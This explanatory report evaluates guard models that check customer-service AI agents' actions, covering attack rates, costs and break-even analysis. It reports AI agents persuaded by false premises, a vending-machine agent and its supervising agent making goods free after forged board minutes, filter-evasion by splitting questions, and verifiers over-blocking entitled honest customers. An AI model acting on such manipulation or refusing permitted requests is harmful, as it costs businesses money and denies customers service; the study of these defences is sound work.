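The guarded agent did better than the unguarded agent every time. But its lead shrank with the supervisor story, because it completed three fewer tasks while the unguarded agent's total stayed the same. These attacks were also mild, since the false claim was a single line written in advance in the simulated customer's instructions and was identical in every task.

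*PolicyGuide*, a later paper by the same team, used a much better attacker on Nakash and colleagues' 20 airline cases: CRAFT, the automated attacker that reads the policy and plans a false premise. Against GPT 5.4, CRAFT succeeded in 16 of 80 conversations (20.0%) without a guard and 10 of 80 (12.5%) with PolicyGuard.

CRAFT had succeeded in 70% of attempts when GPT-4o was the agent. The set-ups may differ in other ways, such as which model played the attacker. The comparison still suggests that newer agents are harder to manipulate, and it is better evidence of this than a comparison between two unrelated benchmarks.

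### The harder test

Hashemi Rad and colleagues added both guards to TACT-Bench, where the customer doesn't know the policy but works through a list of tactics as the agent refuses. They wrote the code for ToolGuard and the checklist for PolicyGuard by hand for their invented retailer. As in the airline tests, PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent it was checking.

ToolGuard reduced the attack-induced failure rate by 8.35 percentage points on average, and PolicyGuard reduced it by 9.41. About 30% of attacked conversations still failed. The table gives averages for the six agents.

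| | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked conversations that failed | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Agent took a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Agent only left the allowed request undone | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Honest requests completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

PolicyGuard cut forbidden and unauthorised actions by about 62%, and ToolGuard cut them by about half. The total failure rate greatly understates how well both guards prevented losses, because it also counts allowed requests that agents failed to complete. Neither guard reduced those failures, which made up more than three-quarters of the failures that remained with PolicyGuard.

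PolicyGuard also had a serious drawback that doesn't appear in the failure rate. It blocked at least one call in 24.7% of conversations with honest customers. Some of those blocks were justified, because the agent had proposed the wrong action or skipped a step. But in 101 of these 1,242 conversations (8.1%), PolicyGuard blocked a call that the customer was entitled to and never approved it, and all but one of those 101 conversations failed.

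In one of them, the customer's account showed that the company had already approved a refund without a return. The agent found the approval, read the details back to the customer and got an explicit yes. The verifier blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim, even though the company recorded such reviews as approvals on the account. The agent eventually handed the customer to a member of staff.

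ToolGuard blocked calls in only 32 honest conversations, and every blocked call was one that the task didn't authorise. But it can miss calls that break policy. One customer asked for a password-reset link to an email address on file, after saying that she could no longer open that inbox. The policy required a secure recovery process instead, but ToolGuard's code allowed the call because the address matched the company's records. A verifier that reads the conversation has the information needed to block that call.

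The guards did less well when the attacker built rapport through an honest task and then gave commands. PolicyGuard lowered Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate in these conversations from 51.3% to 46.1%, and GPT-5.6-SOL's from 56.9% to 44.7%. With PolicyGuard, the two agents transferred 19 and 29 customers to staff before the attack began, compared with 1 and 2 without it. The researchers excluded those conversations, so the lower failure rates partly reflect these early transfers.

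### Why one verifier looks both strong and weak

With PolicyGuard, agents scored perfectly on refusal tasks in the airline study but still failed about 30% of the time in TACT-Bench. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies define failure. In the airline study, an agent passes a refusal task if it makes no forbidden change. In eight of TACT-Bench's 17 scenarios, the agent must also complete a permitted request after resisting the attack. If only forbidden and unauthorised actions count as failures, the TACT-Bench failure rate with PolicyGuard is 6.6%.

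The main airline results also come from *τ²-Bench*'s ordinary customers, who aren't following a plan to defeat the agent. The test with CRAFT used the same airline, model and verifier, and the attack still worked in one attempt out of eight. Perfect refusals with ordinary customers are therefore weak evidence of how the verifier will do against somebody who has prepared a story.

PolicyGuard's effect on honest customers also varied. It caused no overall drop in completed changes at the airline, but it cut completed requests at the retailer by about seven percentage points. The airline agents may have shown no drop because they completed few changes without a guard. GPT 5.4, for example, reliably completed only five of 26. That doesn't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reliably completed 13 without a guard and 15 with one. The policies and checklists differ too, so a company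 can't tell from either study how many of its own customers a verifier would turn away.

ToolGuard's results reversed for a simpler reason. Kang and colleagues used code that GPT 5.4 wrote from a human-checked list of rules. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote their own checks and, before the experiment, confirmed that the code allowed every correct action in the benchmark. They also tried 23 forbidden calls, and the code blocked 21. This is good engineering, and a company could do the same with its own records. But it means the code had already been tested on the benchmark's own scenarios, and a company can't test its code in advance against an attack that nobody has thought of.

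### A small model trained as a guard

PolicyGuard prompts an existing model. In AgentPolicyForge, Shang and colleagues instead trained a model to judge tool calls. They started with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run itself.

Training took ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests. It kept a library of strategies and added new ones that passed a test. An agent with no policy turned the requests into tool calls, and the researchers ran the calls in a simulated environment to see what happened. They then trained the guard on equal numbers of calls that followed the policy and calls that broke it, including cases it had just got wrong. The guard receives the customer's request, the proposed call, the policy and the relevant records, but not the result of running the call.

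The trained guard let attacks through in 8.2% of forbidden cases, compared with 14.8% when the agent relied on the policy in its own prompt. It blocked 7.5% of allowed cases, compared with 8.8% for the agent relying on its prompt.

Training made the guard stricter as well as more accurate. Before training, the same model let through 19.6% of attacks but blocked only 3.6% of allowed requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, let through 10.5% of attacks and blocked 5.2% of allowed requests with no special training. A company may therefore get much of the benefit by giving an existing model a good prompt.

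These results cover only the ten types of rule that the researchers also used in training. On a separate set of tasks performed by several cooperating agents, the trained guard stopped at least one call in 12 of 18 harmless cases. Cases in this set averaged about 15 calls, so even occasional false alarms could interrupt most of them. The sample is tiny, but a verifier that checks every step of a long job needs a much lower error rate per call than one that checks a single refund.

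The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the agent that proposed the calls had never seen the policy. The test therefore measures the guard alone, not how it would perform with an agent that was also trying to follow the rules.

Shang and colleagues also tested PolicyGuard-4B, a small model that Wen and colleagues trained to detect violations in records of web tasks. It let through 32.5% of attacks and blocked 2.8% of allowed requests. These results don't apply to Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard, which is a different system.

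### Following the whole procedure

A verifier that checks only state-changing calls may intervene too late. For example, if a telecom agent skips the diagnosis while troubleshooting a fault, PolicyGuard has no such call to check.

PolicyGuide turns the policy into a map of the steps each kind of request requires. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier identifies which requests are still open, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and prompts the agent to do it next. Ordinary software stores the position on the map, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long chat. If the agent proposes a state-changing call too early, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

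The table shows how many tasks GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four runs, according to *PolicyGuide*.

| Business | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The workflow approach made a large difference in telecom, where the order of steps matters most, and very little in retail. At the airline, it helped the agent complete more legitimate changes, but the agent reliably refused in 91.7% of refusal tasks, compared with 100% with PolicyGuard. It did best against CRAFT, which succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, or about seven conversations out of 80. The figure for PolicyGuard was ten, so the difference between the two guards could be chance.

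The map was much less useful when the agent had to follow it without a verifier. With the map in its own prompt, GPT 5.4 reliably solved 48% of the airline tasks, barely more than with no map. In a 40-task retail test, its score fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. Together with the self-check experiment, these results suggest that an agent does better when something outside the conversation keeps track of the rules.

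After PolicyGuide removes one premature call, it stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message. An agent that ignores its advice and immediately tries again will therefore get the forbidden call through. Kang and colleagues designed it this way so the agent could recover without repeated interruptions. A company worried about fraud would probably want it to keep blocking calls.

### How customers deceive the verifier

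A forbidden call runs only if the agent proposes it and the verifier passes it:

$$P(\text{call runs})=P(\text{agent proposes it})\times P(\text{verifier passes it}\mid\text{agent proposes it}).$$

The last term is easy to misjudge because a verifier might catch nearly all the forbidden calls that agents make through carelessness and still pass many that they make because a customer persuaded them. A story that convinced the first model may well convince the second, particularly when both are copies of the same model.

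The airline tests give some sign that the agent and the verifier may share weaknesses. On ordinary refusal tasks, PolicyGuard blocked all 14 of the state-changing calls that GPT 5.4 proposed, though with so few calls, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. If it had caught even 79% of the calls that CRAFT induced, the attack's success rate should have fallen from 20% to about 4%, but it fell only to 12.5%. Shared weaknesses could explain the gap, but the numbers are small, and an attacker who keeps talking after a block gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake.

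Using a verifier from a different developer might reduce the overlap. Every verifier in Kang and colleagues' experiments came from the same developer as its agent, so they didn't test this. Shang and colleagues paired a Qwen guard with a Claude agent, but their agent didn't have the policy, so its mistakes weren't failures to resist persuasion. Models from different developers are also trained on much of the same text, so the same stories may fool both.

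Hiding the customer's words from the verifier would protect it from persuasion but also make it useless for many legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues tried this with a version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, showing the verifier the tool calls and their results but none of the chat. The agent failed all 104 conversations that required a change, because the verifier couldn't see that the customer had agreed. With the chat restored, the agent completed 26% of them.

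PolicyGuard's instruction to trust only facts that a tool result confirms doesn't help when an insured traveller claims to be ill. A verifier that applies the instruction strictly will block every sick customer with a valid claim, while one that makes an exception for illness will also let through customers who lie about being ill.

The verifier can also approve a call based on false information from the agent. Kang and colleagues found two cases in which PolicyGuard passed an invalid call on a refusal task. In one, it relied on the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and in the other, on the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, but if it hadn't checked the balance or the flight, the errors would have entered the records. If a customer misleads the agent, the agent may pass the false claim to the verifier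 just as confidently.

Like checks in code, PolicyGuard misses verbal commitments. PolicyGuide runs on every customer message, but only before the agent writes its reply, and nothing checks the finished reply. Private information can leak the same way, because an agent can tell a stranger what somebody else bought after only a read-only lookup. Kang and colleagues suggest covering such cases by running the verifier more often, which would cost more.

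A company also has to decide what happens when the verifier breaks down. In TACT-Bench, PolicyGuard let a call through whenever the verifier returned an error or an unreadable answer. This happened 22 times, always with GPT-OSS-120B. Blocking those calls would have been safer, but then verifier faults would also block calls made for honest customers.

### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

Anthropic tried a looser form of supervision in a real shop. In spring 2025, it worked with the AI safety company Andon Labs to have a Claude model called Claudius run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Staff soon talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers were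 getting the staff discount, Claudius announced it would end the discounts but resumed them within days.

For the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools. It also added another Claude agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and rule on requests for special treatment. According to *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half.

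The chief executive was less effective than it appears from those figures. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The shop also lost revenue through refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Making Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, seems to have helped more.

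Anthropic also lent a version of the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose journalists tried to break it (Joanna Stern, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, 2025). At first, Claudius ran without a second model supervising it. One reporter, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free. Staff also got it to buy a PlayStation 5 as a marketing expense, and it then gave the console away.

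Anthropic then installed the newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge, and the giveaways stopped for a while. Long came back with a forged document describing the shop as a public-benefit company whose purpose included bringing joy to the newspaper's staff. She also produced fake minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended the chief executive's authority to approve decisions and halted all profit-making sales.

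Claudius took the documents to Seymour Cash. After the two agents discussed them, Cash, the chief executive, accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything in the shop became free again. By the end of the trial, the business was more than $1,000 in debt. Long had chosen a story that would persuade the supervisor as well as the shopkeeper, since a chief executive is supposed to obey the board. A message to Andon Labs, which ran the machine, would have exposed the forgery.

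## What a guard model costs and when it pays

A guard model adds computing costs, makes customers wait longer, and wrongly blocks some of them. In the published tests, a verifier's computing costs about a cent per conversation. Wrongly blocked customers are likely to cost the company far more, so whether a guard model saves money depends mainly on how many customers it wrongly blocks and how much the company would lose to each successful attack.

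### The computing bill

Kang and colleagues recorded what their airline tests cost with and without PolicyGuard, their verifier for state-changing calls. Each row below covers 200 conversations.

| Agent and verifier | Spending without guard | Spending with PolicyGuard | Extra per conversation | Mean duration without guard | Mean duration with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | $10.83 | $13.08 | 1.1 cents | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
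| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $50.26 | 1.6 cents | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $19.86 | 0.7 cents | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

The verifier raised spending by 21% for GPT 5.4 and by 7% to 8% for the other two agents. For a company with a million such conversations a year, 1.1 cents each comes to about $11,000.

Checks in code can cost more to run than a guard model. ToolGuard makes no model calls during a conversation, but with it the Claude agent's bill rose to $58.76 and the Gemini agent's to $21.45, both more than with PolicyGuard. Only the GPT 5.4 agent cost less with ToolGuard, at $11.67. The higher bills probably came from agents retrying after a block, since each retry makes the agent's model reread the conversation. In conversations that required a change, ToolGuard added an average of 3.9 to 5.8 agent and customer messages, compared with 1.7 to 3.8 for PolicyGuard. The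 researchers estimate that ToolGuard's code also made seven to ten extra record lookups in each of these conversations, which adds to the load on the company's database.

These costs exclude the work of writing the checks, keeping them in line with the policy and handling complaints about blocked requests. But Kang and colleagues spent only about $680 on nearly all their experiments, so a company could afford to test a verifier on its own policy first.

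### Waiting for a verdict

Checks that passed took a median of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wait is awkward because the customer has often just agreed to a booking or a refund and expects it to go through.

GPT 5.4's verifier ran 1.27 times per conversation on average. If blocked checks take about as long as passed ones, the checks account for roughly 10 of the 13 extra seconds. Most of the rest probably comes from the additional conversation after a block.

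The same 13 seconds would be a smaller percentage increase in a conversation with a real customer, because a person may take a minute to find a reservation number, while a simulated customer answers within seconds. Kang and colleagues also ran the verifier without caching. A live system would probably respond faster with caching, which lets a model reuse its work on text it has already read, such as the policy. The tests did not measure whether customers give up while they wait.

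Some filters can avoid most of this delay by scoring a reply while the agent is still writing it, but a verifier has to finish its check before the refund can go through.

### A smaller verifier

Kang and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier, keeping GPT 5.4 as the agent. The median check took 2.6 seconds, and conversations lasted 32.8 seconds on average, almost the same as with no guard. Spending was about 13% lower than with the full-size verifier, which would leave an extra cost of roughly 0.3 cents per conversation.

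The smaller verifier improved reliability half as much as the full-size one. With it, the agent handled 52% of tasks correctly in all four runs, compared with 46% without a guard and 58% with the full-size verifier. It reliably refused in 22 of the 24 refusal tasks instead of all 24. The two verifiers differ by only three tasks out of 50, so another test could easily show a smaller or larger loss.

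The small model also needed the checklist that PolicyGuard supplies for each tool. When it had only the written policy, reliability fell to 44%, slightly below the result with no guard.

Saving money on the agent is riskier. With GPT 5.4-mini as both agent and verifier, the guard raised reliability from 20% to 36%. This was a large improvement, but even without a guard, the full-size agent was more reliable.

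### Checking fewer things

The easiest way to limit cost and delay is to check only state-changing calls, as PolicyGuard does. Also checking every reply for false promises would need many more verifier calls, because GPT 5.4's conversations that required a change averaged about 19 agent and customer messages without a guard.

Another approach is to screen everything with a cheap check and send only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first sends on a share $p$ of cases, the expected cost per case is

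$$c_1+p\,c_2.$$

This is cheaper than using the second check on everything if $c_1$ is less than $(1-p)\,c_2$.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter for weapons information, added 23.7% to the computing cost of the model they protected. The estimate is based on the cost of each token in a sample of real conversations and assumes an efficient set-up. The filters run on every conversation, including those in which nobody asks for anything sensitive.

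In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the older filters by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. So they built a filter that reads the reply together with the question. It was harder to fool, but cost 50% more than the older system.

To reduce the cost, they put a smaller filter in front, at about a third of the cost of the second one. It sent on about 10% of traffic. Taking the second filter's cost as 1, the expected cost is

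$$\tfrac13+0.10\times1\approx0.43.$$

The first filter accounts for about 77% of that total, so most of any further reduction had to come from there. In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the protected model already produces as it writes. They calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

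The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading question and reply | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
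| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older filter system, not by the protected model. If the older system added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did, the new one would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the older system in this comparison used different filters and protected a different model.

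The version with two filters cost 5.4 times less than the single filter, but only part of that saving came from screening, since a newer second filter alone had already cut the cost to a third. The final system's better security is less certain than its lower cost, because its vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't add a probe, because it can't access the model's internal activity. It could still use a small filter that passes the messages it flags to a larger one. But any attack the small filter misses, such as a polite lie about insurance, never reaches the larger one.

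Screening also saves less when the first check flags many cases. PolicyGuard blocked 44% of the state-changing calls it checked for GPT 5.4, while the weapons probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. If a small verifier costing 0.3 cents per conversation sent 44% of its cases to the full-size one at 1.1 cents, the expected cost would be about 0.8 cents, which saves less than a third compared with using the full-size verifier on every conversation.

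For refunds, screening by amount may work better than screening by wording. Code can let small refunds through and send large ones to the verifier at almost no cost, as long as it keeps a running total for each customer.

### Most of the people stopped are honest

Even a fairly accurate guard can stop far more honest customers than attackers. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained let through 8.22% of attacks and blocked 7.48% of requests it should have allowed. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them (0.1%) are attacks. At those rates, the guard would stop about 92 attacks and about 7,500 honest conversations.

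If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, the share of stopped conversations that are attacks is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.001\times0.9178}{0.001\times0.9178+0.999\times0.0748}\approx0.012.$$

About 1.2% of the people the guard blocked would be attackers. A support employee who reviewed every blocked conversation would get used to approving them, and might approve an attacker's too. For half of the blocked conversations to be attacks, either attacks would have to make up about 7.5% of all conversations or the guard's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

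A real company's guard would probably stop fewer than 7,500 honest customers, because Shang and colleagues' honest cases are synthetic and all involve something the policy regulates. If only one honest conversation in ten involved a request like those in the test, the guard would stop about 750 honest customers, which is still eight times the number of attackers.

A blocked call also doesn't always stop the agent from completing a customer's task. Shang and colleagues count an honest case as over-blocked if the guard stops any call in it, and they didn't test whether the agent could recover. In one of the airline tasks that Kang and colleagues examined, PolicyGuard blocked nine calls across four runs, some of them for fussy reasons. The agent still completed the task in all four runs, compared with three out of four without a guard.

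A company can also use milder responses than blocking. Shang and colleagues' guard returns one of five verdicts, from "pass" to "block", and in their main results only "block" stops the call. A "verify" verdict could send the request to a staff member, which takes some time but doesn't turn the customer away.

The guard also looks better than the policy in the agent's prompt. In the same 100,000 conversations, the prompt alone would allow about seven more successful attacks and reject about 1,300 more honest requests than the guard. Most companies would use both, but Shang and colleagues didn't test that combination. If the agent and the guard rejected different honest customers, together they would reject more than either would alone.

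### A break-even rule

A guard pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of running it and of wrongly stopping customers:

$$n_a\,\Delta s\,L \;>\; C+n_h\,\Delta f\,w.$$

On the left, $n_a$ is the number of attacks, $\Delta s$ is the reduction in the share that succeed, and $L$ is the average loss from each success. On the right, $C$ is the running cost, $n_h$ is the number of honest customers, $\Delta f$ is the increase in the share who wrongly fail to get what they asked for, and $w$ is the average cost of each such failure. A company that can estimate the cost of the delay should add it to the right-hand side.

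To find the reduction in success, a company has to run the same attacks on its agent with and without the guard. The share of attacks that the guard blocks doesn't measure this reduction, because an agent with a policy refuses most attacks on its own. Many of the 92 blocked attacks in the earlier example would have failed anyway.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues made this comparison in TACT-Bench. On average, PolicyGuard cut forbidden and unauthorised actions by 10.7 percentage points, but it also cut the share of honest requests completed by 6.8 points. The change in the overall failure rate suits this rule less well because it includes allowed requests left undone, which cost the company no refund money.

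This example combines these results with some invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 of the company's 100,000 conversations involve a refund or another change, including all 100 attacks. Running the verifier on those 10,000 costs 1.1 cents each, or about $110 in total. The verifier also causes about 673 of the 9,900 honest requests to fail, and fixing each failure takes $5 of staff time, or about $3,370 in total. The company therefore spends about $3,480 to prevent an average of 10.7 successful attacks.

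| Loss from each successful attack | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 voucher | $540 | −$2,940 |
| $300 refund | $3,210 | −$270 |
| $1,000 refund | $10,700 | +$7,220 |
| $1,899 sofa | $20,320 | +$16,840 |

The break-even loss is about $325 per successful attack. The $50 voucher matches what the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* allows for each passenger on a delayed flight, and the sofa is the one a TACT-Bench agent replaced without an inspection. At these rates, this verifier isn't worth using to protect vouchers, but it is worth considering for expensive furniture.

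The break-even loss depends heavily on the cost of wrongly refusing a customer. If some refused customers leave for a competitor and the average cost is $50 instead of $5, the break-even loss rises to about $3,160. It also depends on the number of attacks, and would fall to about $30 if 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were attacks, perhaps because a successful story had spread online.

A guard has fewer successful attacks to prevent when the agent resists more of them itself. Without a guard, attackers got Claude Opus 4.8 to take a forbidden action in about 6% of conversations. Even a perfect verifier would therefore prevent only about six successes per 100 attacks, so with the same costs it would pay for itself only if each success cost more than about $580. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' combined score also suggests that better agents benefit less from a guard. An agent gets credit for refusing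 an attack only to the extent that it also completes matching honest requests. PolicyGuard raised this score by 2.03 points on average but lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-SOL.

A company should also compare a verifier with cheaper checks. In the same benchmark, ToolGuard's code prevented 8.9 successful attacks per 100 attempts without reducing the share of honest requests completed. On these figures, choosing PolicyGuard instead would prevent fewer than two more successful attacks for an extra $3,480, which makes sense only if each one costs the company more than about $1,900. This leaves out the cost of writing ToolGuard's code, which also had the advantage of being tested beforehand on the benchmark's own scenarios.

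Using the verifier only for large refunds can change the result. Suppose one honest request in ten is for more than $300, and all 100 attackers ask for that much. The verifier would then wrongly stop about 67 honest customers instead of 673, and the total cost would fall to about $350. Preventing 10.7 losses of at least $300 would save more than $3,200. Some attackers would presumably learn to ask for less, but a cap on unchecked refunds would limit what each could take.

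### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter, based on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill.

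The rate at which costs fall varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. A small verifier that relies on long-established abilities may therefore get cheaper more slowly than the average rate. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model applies a refund policy.

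If the verifier's computing cost fell 13-fold, from about $110 to $9, the break-even loss in the illustration would drop only from $325 to $315. The company would still have to pay staff to help wrongly refused customers, keep the checklists up to date and settle disputes. Customers would wait less only if the cheaper model were also faster. Lower prices also help attackers, since a fraudster who uses a model to write messages can afford more attempts.

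Cheaper computing could matter more if the company spent the savings on a more accurate verifier. If a better model prevented as many attacks for the same 1.1 cents but cut the extra failures among honest customers from 6.8% to 1%, the break-even loss would fall from $325 to about $57.
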